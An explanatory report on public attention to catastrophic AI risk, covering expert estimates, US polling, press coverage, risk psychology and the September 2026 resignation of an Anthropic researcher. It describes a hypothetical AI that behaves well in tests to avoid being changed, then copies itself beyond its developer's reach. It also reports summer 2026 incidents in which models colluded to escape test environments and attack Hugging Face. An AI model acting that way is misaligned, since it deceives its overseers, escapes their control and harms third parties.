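# Public attention to catastrophic AI risk and its effects on policy and technical progress

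## What are catastrophic AI risks, and how could attention to them affect anything?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. It would be an existential catastrophe, for example, if people survived but permanently lost control of their own affairs to machines. Discussion of both risks centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

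There are two main routes to such a catastrophe. One is misuse, in which a person intends the harm and the AI helps. A small group that wanted to start a pandemic today would probably fail for lack of expertise, but a model with a specialist's knowledge of biology could provide some of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI developer and executive it asked in private named a deadly pathogen as the risk that worried them most.

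In a loss of control scenario, an AI system causes harm that no one intended. Suppose a company lets an AI system design its own successor, and the successor pursues a slightly different goal from the one the company intended. It behaves well in tests because the company would change it if it failed. Later it copies itself to computers the company does not own, and the company cannot switch it off. Today's systems are not capable of this, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report (cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

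### How likely is a catastrophe?

Writers on the subject often describe AI catastrophes as low-probability, though many researchers think the probability is higher than that suggests and others think it is even lower. Axios reported that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the risk is not zero and declined to go further.

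Surveying many people reduces the influence of outliers, but the answers are still guesses. For a 2026 study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks. Axios reported that they gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 even if companies and governments try to prevent it, and more than 20% if they do not. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify if it did enough damage, so the researchers' estimate for a million deaths from dangerous capabilities is at most 12% and may be well below that.

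Estimates drop steeply once the threshold is a body count. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put questions to a standing panel of AI experts, to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's answers depended on how fast the technology advances up to 2030:

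| AI progress to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The most quoted estimate of extinction risk comes from a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Respondents estimated the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date specified. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

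Wording also affects the result. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 researchers about extinction through human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about extinction from AI advances. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be a likelier cause than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the inconsistency makes the estimates unreliable. Forecasts of timing are even less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to two descriptions of roughly human-level AI for which researchers' median dates were more than 69 years apart.

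Some social scientists would rather not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue that such questions hide the uncertainty among researchers and treat them as if they had privileged access to the future. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she blames misunderstandings for its poor reputation. Instead of asking for probabilities, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 which one thing worried them most about AI. Their survey received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk; 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

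The 3% is neither a probability of extinction nor the share of researchers who think extinction is possible. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can consistently worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. The answers are also more than two years old, and fewer than one in twelve of the invited researchers replied. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because the questions differ, comparing the two surveys cannot show how far opinion has shifted.

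The sceptics who put the risk near zero also give reasons for their view. LeCun told Axios that current systems are "still not very good at reasoning" and will not reach human level for quite a while (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman disputes recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same, in an accelerating cycle until humans lost control of it. He grants that existing systems improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. But people still set the objective in each case, and he asks what objective could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares the problem to the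 seventy-year effort to make a living cell from plain chemicals, in which chemists have produced many of the components but nobody has got them to sustain one another.

This is a fair account of what nobody has yet demonstrated, but a weaker case for a probability near zero. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Misuse requires only a model that can pass on existing dangerous knowledge, not runaway improvement. People also disagree about whose scepticism should count. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which might explain some low estimates. A sceptic can answer that people study those concepts because they were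 already worried.

Language models' estimates of the risk vary less than experts' do. Kauk asked 241 models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks these answers probably reflect published human estimates, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist.

### Why a small probability can still matter

Even a reader who settles on a low figure has a reason to care about it, and the reason takes one line of arithmetic. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do:

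expected deaths = probability × people killed = 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction that 80 million people will die. If a hundred Earths each ran the risk once, on average one would lose everybody, and 8 billion deaths divided by a hundred Earths is 80 million. Expected deaths are useful for comparing an unlikely disaster with familiar ones, and for judging what a precaution is worth. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses them to judge a precaution in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writing that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

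The trouble with this calculation is that it sets no minimum probability below which a risk can be ignored. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction still comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count the people who would otherwise be born in later centuries, say a million billion of them, a one-in-a-billion chance comes to an expected loss of a million lives. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can then claim priority for everyone's money and effort. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed robber talks his victim into handing over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to outweigh the loss.

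Nobody could use past cases to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, although the expected loss differs a thousandfold. Delaying AI could also carry a tiny risk, because it might delay a discovery that would have saved humanity from a different disaster. When probabilities are this small, the result of an expected-loss calculation depends on guesses.

How much this objection weakens the case for attention to AI depends on the probability of catastrophe. A risk of 5% or even 1% is too large for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to hold, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. But those figures come from surveys in which the respondents were guessing. The surveys are probably too weak to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk, but strong enough to make an estimate of one in a billion look overconfident.

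The sum also shows why the pace of AI progress matters to people who worry about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's table, the median forecast for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2% to 10% if progress is rapid. If a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, those eight percentage points add at least 64 million expected deaths. This estimate subtracts one median from another and assumes that speed itself causes the difference, but the panel's questions only partly isolate the effect of speed. If the estimate is even roughly right, anything that speeds AI up or slows it down changes the risk, and attention to the risk might do either.

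### Kinds of attention

Attention here covers awareness, concern and salience. People are aware of a risk if they have heard of it, and concerned if they say, when asked, that it worries them. The risk is salient to them if they rank it high enough to change how they vote or act. Concern can be widespread while salience stays low. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts a poll in which 53% of American adults thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity with the ordinary lives those same people still lead, which include using chatbots. Votes, donations and calls to legislators are better tests of salience than chatbot use, though, since one person's abstaining from chatbots would change nothing.

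Public attention, meaning that of voters and newspaper readers, differs from the elite attention of researchers, executives, officials and legislators, who can act on a worry directly. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is an example of elite attention. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. An example of public attention came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of risking human extinction. According to Klainerman, his posts drew more than 170 million views within days, though views are evidence of little beyond awareness.

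### From attention to the pace of AI

The pace of progress is how fast capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do as measured by tests or by use, improve per unit of calendar time. It depends on four main inputs. Computing power comes from specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as quadrupling the computing power. Capital pays for chips, buildings and salaries. Skilled people find better algorithms, increasingly with AI's help. To gauge where AI development was heading, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about much the same things in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*: research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure construction.

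Attention can change the pace only by changing one of these inputs or how companies use them. Sometimes it does so one person at a time. Gowers recounts that Jacob Tsimerman, just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Attention could also have larger effects in several ways, and more than one may operate at once.

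- From attention to law to pace. Worried voters or officials press for rules, and the rules limit computing power, require tests or hold a model back. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could leave development inside the company untouched, so a new law is not yet evidence of a slower pace.
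- From attention to investment or rivalry to pace. To warn that a technology could end the world is also to claim that it is extraordinarily powerful. LeCun told Axios that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Investors who believe the claim may put in more money, and governments may hurry for fear that a rival will get there first. This path leads to faster progress.
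- From attention to company conduct. With no law in force, employees and customers can still push a company to test longer or to withhold a model. Some researchers also decline to discuss dangerous capabilities, for fear that a true description would help an attacker. Competition limits how far any of this goes: the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.
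- From capabilities to attention. Here the causation runs the other way. A new model does something startling, and people take notice because of it.

The last path makes the others hard to test. Coxon published his warning on 8 September 2026. Klainerman points out that on the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars. A chart of that month would show attention and capabilities rising together, but not which had affected the other. To judge whether his warning affected the pace of AI, one needs some idea of what companies, investors and legislators would have done that autumn without it.

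## How much attention do the public and the press pay to these risks?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet only 6% of voters in a national poll that June put AI among their two most important issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). These figures do not conflict, because the first measures concern about AI and the second measures how important voters consider it relative to other issues. A lot of the apparent disagreement between polls on AI risk comes from pollsters asking different questions in this way.

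### How the question affects the answer

In spring 2023, the polling company YouGov, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risk ("xrisk"), each questioned Americans about AI and extinction. They did so within a few weeks of each other, so comparing their results is a good way to test how question wording affects answers. The Observatory reports its results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

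| What the pollster asked | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| How likely is it within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Which three events could cause human extinction within 100 years? (Existential Risk Observatory) | AI among the three | 12% |
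| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Which of these is the most likely cause of extinction? (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

The question about concern gave the highest figure, and Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could have understood it in several ways. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not wipe out humanity, but would be horrified if it did, can truthfully answer "very concerned". YouGov's question about likelihood had no time limit, so a respondent could say "somewhat likely" with the year 3000 in mind. Rethink Priorities set time limits, and the fall from 22% to 9% shows how much the date matters, since the same people answered both questions on the same scale.

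The 4% is the easiest figure to misread, because the question measures only how AI ranks against other threats. Nuclear war was chosen by 42%, and AI came below all four of the other named threats. People can rank AI low while thinking it quite dangerous. For example, someone who gave nuclear war a 25% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance would have chosen nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said little or not at all. So at least some of YouGov's 46% probably gave little day-to-day thought to the end of the human race.

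The Existential Risk Observatory's question is the only one in the table that does not mention AI. Respondents write down three possible causes of extinction, and the Observatory counts them as aware if AI is one of them. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The share has risen in every survey:

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
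| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory's 34% is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73% mainly because the Observatory asked an open question, which counts only the people who think of AI unaided, while Quinnipiac's question named AI. Quinnipiac also asked people to react to a statement that is hard to rule out, that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival.

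Open questions do not always give the lower figure, though. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave Americans a list of eleven possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. AI was picked by 16%, nuclear war by 55%, climate change by 34% and a pandemic by 26%. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without being shown a list. A list reminds people of other threats as well as AI, including asteroids and the death of the bees. The samples also differed. YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult population, while the Observatory recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific's users may well read more about AI than most Americans do.

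With 300 respondents, the 34% has a margin of sampling error of about five points either way. If the previous sample was the same size, the true rise since December 2025 could be anything from about 3 to 17 points. Awareness has probably risen, but how fast is uncertain. The Observatory says that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own and that some participants do not take every question seriously.

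### What has changed since 2023

General unease about AI grew sharply early in this period and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by the following summer. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, although AI became far more capable over those three years.

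The warnings of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, seem to have had little effect on this general mood. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said the same in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Different pollsters can get different answers to the same question, so comparing these two polls could miss a small change, but a large one is unlikely.

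Extinction may be a different matter. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the same poll, 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% put the risk at very small or none. In Jain's June poll, only 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Someone who sees a moderate chance that AI *could* destroy humanity need not think it likely that it *will*, so the two polls don't show that belief in the danger more than doubled over the summer. Such a person also need not be terrified, despite Landymore's headline.

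The Observatory asked the same question both times, so the rise it found, from 24% to 34%, is better evidence of a change. It tentatively attributes the rise to faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry as the warnings appeared. The September polls in America were all taken within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether concern stayed as high for the rest of the autumn.

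### Which dangers, and what to do about them

People who worry about AI are often concerned about misuse or job losses rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which did not ask people to choose between the two, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

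A large majority wants more caution about the pace of AI, however pollsters word the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach.

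Support for stopping altogether depends much more on the wording. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Politico's poll the same month found 48% in favour of a pause, but the alternative was to carry on for the sake of AI's benefits. Some of that 48% would probably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

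Mentioning counter-arguments also affects poll results, though less. In 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of respondents supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but told respondents that some technology leaders opposed a pause, and 51% supported one. One of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support, so other differences between the polls may partly explain the lower figure.

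That spring, 70% of Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities already said a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Public support for regulation therefore predates the warnings of 2026, which cannot have created it.

### A partisan divide opens

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity, but liberals have since become more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

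Republicans looked more worried about AI than Democrats in some earlier polls, but YouGov's poll of August 2025 is weak evidence of which party feared AI more. In it, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI from a list of likely causes of extinction. Respondents could pick only three causes, and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats therefore had fewer picks left for AI.

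Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%, so the national figure does not show the reversal. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people may trust a technology more when their own party oversees it. Two surveys are not enough to test that explanation, but they do show that the reversal began before Coxon's resignation.

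How wide the divide looks depends on the question:

| Question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly, June (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too quickly, September (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious, September (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

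The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two questions about speed are nearly the same, and the national totals were close (65% and 64%), but the gap between the parties was more than four times as wide in September. Perhaps the September warnings divided the parties, or the two pollsters reach different kinds of Republican. A second poll by either of them would help show which. Even in the September poll, a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

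### Concern without priority

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, is the clearest evidence that many people can worry about AI without making it a political priority. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only about 2% both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. That 2% made up roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI that high, so most voters who prioritized AI had some other reason, perhaps their jobs.

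Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. This fits 2023 data from Rethink Priorities, which found that daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting it to cause extinction. Losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and people can at least try to prepare for it.

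Another possible explanation is that some voters fear AI but see no way to vote against it. In Labow's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats on the issue and 21% the Republicans. Limiting people to two issues also leaves out anyone who would rank AI third. And some of the 27% may not firmly believe that extinction is likely. Telling a pollster so has no consequences, and a person who truly expected it would have little reason to rank the cost of living higher.

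If salience is low because the danger is too abstract, a visible accident could raise it quickly. If it is low because voters see no party worth trusting on AI, a credible candidate might do more. Jain's poll ended three months before Coxon resigned, so it cannot show whether salience rose along with awareness that autumn, or how many people had AI in mind when they voted in November.

### What the press covers

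News outlets gave little coverage to extinction from AI in the years when awareness of it was low. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the harms each article described, and it found 47,731 harms in 38% of the articles. Among the six categories of harm, societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental risks.

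That ranking depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period, but its list of risks combined socioeconomic and environmental harms. The combined category ranked first. A reader could easily conclude from this result that the press covers environmental harms heavily, whereas the 27-country study would suggest that it neglects them.

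Coverage also varied by country and by politics. Indian and Israeli outlets gave a much smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa did. Among American outlets, right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Malicious use includes fraud and disinformation as well as catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, so the coverage in right-leaning outlets was not necessarily about catastrophic risk.

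The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they identified for the two samples, often because of paywalls, and coverage in paywalled newspapers may differ from what they sampled. Both samples also end almost two years before the warnings of September 2026.

Within those limits, the coverage is consistent with the Observatory's surveys, in which only 7% of respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022 and 15% in April 2024. Readers would rarely have thought of extinction unprompted if they seldom saw it mentioned. Editors could also have left the subject out because few of their readers had shown interest in it.

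## Why does attention to an unlikely catastrophe rise and fall?

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, far more Americans now name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction than in 2022. Probably few of them reached this view by estimating the odds, since even specialists can only guess at them. Research on older dangers, such as earthquakes and toxic waste, suggests other reasons why attention to a risk can grow quickly and why it often doesn't last.

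### Judging a danger nobody has seen

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, rather than by counting cases. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are easier to think of than words like "lake", and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. Offering people money for accuracy, in another version of the experiment, made no difference.

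The shortcut usually works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. For instance, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade (Sunstein, 2002, *Probability Neglect*), even though the danger may not have changed.

Human extinction has no past examples, so people have to imagine how it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's theory also covers judgments made this way, such as estimating whether a politician will lose an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose support. A person who can easily picture an AI system escaping its developers' control will probably think it more likely than a person who can't. People can therefore overestimate the risk of killer robots, which films have made easy to picture, and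 may think a disaster that no film has shown is impossible.

When a danger provokes strong feelings, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. Someone who would pay $100 to remove either a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $900 is treating two risks as equal when one is a hundred times larger. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that people may value removing two dreaded risks almost equally even if one is 20 times as likely as the other. Sunstein thinks large differences in probability still affect people, but much less than they should.

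Probability neglect can also make people treat a real risk as if it were zero. This makes the theory harder to test on AI, because it is compatible with both panic and indifference. It could explain why so few voters in Jain's poll made AI a priority even when they thought it was likely to cause extinction, but it could have explained the opposite result equally well. Sunstein thinks people's reaction depends on how vivid the danger is. He argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of cases in which things went wrong can cure them of neglect. If so, extinction from AI should be especially easy to neglect until something happens that resembles its early stages.

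Neglecting probability may not be a mistake with AI. Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, when it might make sense to focus on the worst case. Estimates of the chance of doom from AI differ so widely that this exception could apply. But nearly every technology has an imaginable worst case, and always guarding against it leads back to Pascal's mugging.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that Sunstein too often treats disagreement about risk as error. They argue that people's fears also reflect their cultural values, which a democracy should respect when it regulates. Differences in values may help explain why American liberals became more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026 while conservatives did not, although both had access to the same warnings.

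### How a worry spreads and fades

Other people's fears also affect how dangerous something seems. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can seem more plausible as people repeat it. Suppose a researcher warns that a new technology is deadly, and several colleagues repeat the warning. A journalist who cannot judge the claim sees that experts seem to agree, and reports it. Readers who know even less can now easily recall the danger, so it seems more likely to them, and some pass the warning on. Meanwhile, a sceptic keeps quiet to avoid looking callous, which makes the agreement look wider than it is.

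Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. The journalist and the readers take part in an informational cascade, in which people who lack information of their own rely on what others appear to believe. The sceptic takes part in a reputational cascade, in which people go along with a view to win approval or avoid censure. Intelligent people can take part in either. Kuran and Sunstein stress that it is rational to take guidance from others when you know little about a risk, even though a false belief can spread when many people do this.

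Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", set out to start a cascade. Their examples include environmental groups that publicised the toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, and companies that publicised enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. Showing that the alarm about AI spread through an availability cascade therefore wouldn't show that it is mistaken.

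A cascade explains a rise in attention better than a fall. The standard account of the fall is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* after a surge of American interest in the environment. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly. Over time people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause. Some get discouraged or bored, others avoid the subject because it makes them uncomfortable, and a newer issue replaces it. Interest then stays low, with occasional revivals. Simonpoli (2023) sees the same pattern in attention to racism, which dominated social media after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and then largely disappeared from it within months.

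Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it was not exciting or no longer was. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions, since the catastrophe has not happened and a great many people use AI or profit from it. Whether it meets the third is less certain, because each new model or incident can make the subject exciting again.

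A more important difference between AI and Downs's examples is that the danger from AI, if there is one, could grow while the public loses interest, because frontier models keep getting more capable. Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, so in his examples the public lost interest after things had already improved.

Downs relied on his impressions rather than on data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, welfare and three other areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem keeps more attention after the cycle than it had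 at the start. Housing was an exception. Its activity peaked in the 1940s, and the three later periods averaged about the same share of it as the 1930s. Reorganising an office is also only a rough sign of political interest, because the office may go on doing the same work.

### Three resignations

Researchers have left AI companies with similar public warnings several times, and the size of their audiences has varied enormously. This gives a rough test of the theories. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, compares three of the posts:

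| Researcher | Company and date | Words from the post | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about a hundred times as many as Sharma's. The view counts cover different periods, so these ratios are approximate, but no plausible correction would eliminate the gap. Audiences did not simply grow as AI improved, because Sharma's post had fewer views than Leike's had almost two years earlier. Seniority does not explain the gap either, since Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same, including Geoffrey Hinton when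 he left Google in 2023.

Lichtenberg overstates the similarity in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike complained about a company's priorities, whereas Coxon told readers that they might die. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon also wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. If strong feelings make people focus on the outcome, a post about death should reach more people than one about company culture. But vividness explains at most part of the difference, since the warning that "the world is in peril" was also alarming and reached far fewer people.

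By September, readers could also compare Coxon's warning with incidents from that summer. The Inquirer reported that several OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for AI research, without their developers noticing. AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These are plausible focusing events, meaning sudden, visible events that put a problem on the public and political agenda. They fell far short of a catastrophe, but they gave people real examples of developers losing control of AI. When Leike and Sharma gave their warnings, most people had only films to draw on.

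The timing shows that the incidents were not enough by themselves. In July, soon after OpenAI's models had escaped, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for the American government to support tools for limiting the pace of AI development. Yet Lichtenberg finds that this warning, though it came from far more people, drew a weaker political response than Coxon's post, which drew reactions from Republican and Democratic-aligned senators and from British politicians within about 48 hours. The incidents may have made the public more willing to believe a warning without determining which warning would spread.

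**The backlash against data centres.** Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that Americans had turned against the data centres that run AI. In February and March 2026, public opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, polls by Gallup and by YouGov for The Economist each found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area, and 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies might well have welcomed an insider's accusation.

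This would explain why Leike's post had less effect, since data centres were hardly a political issue in 2024. It explains Sharma's less well, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet the post got the smallest audience of the three. People can also resent a data centre for raising their electricity bills without thinking that AI will kill them. General unease about AI in Pew's surveys was almost the same in June 2026 as in 2024, so if the effect of Coxon's post depended on public hostility, that hostility must have been about something narrower than AI in general.

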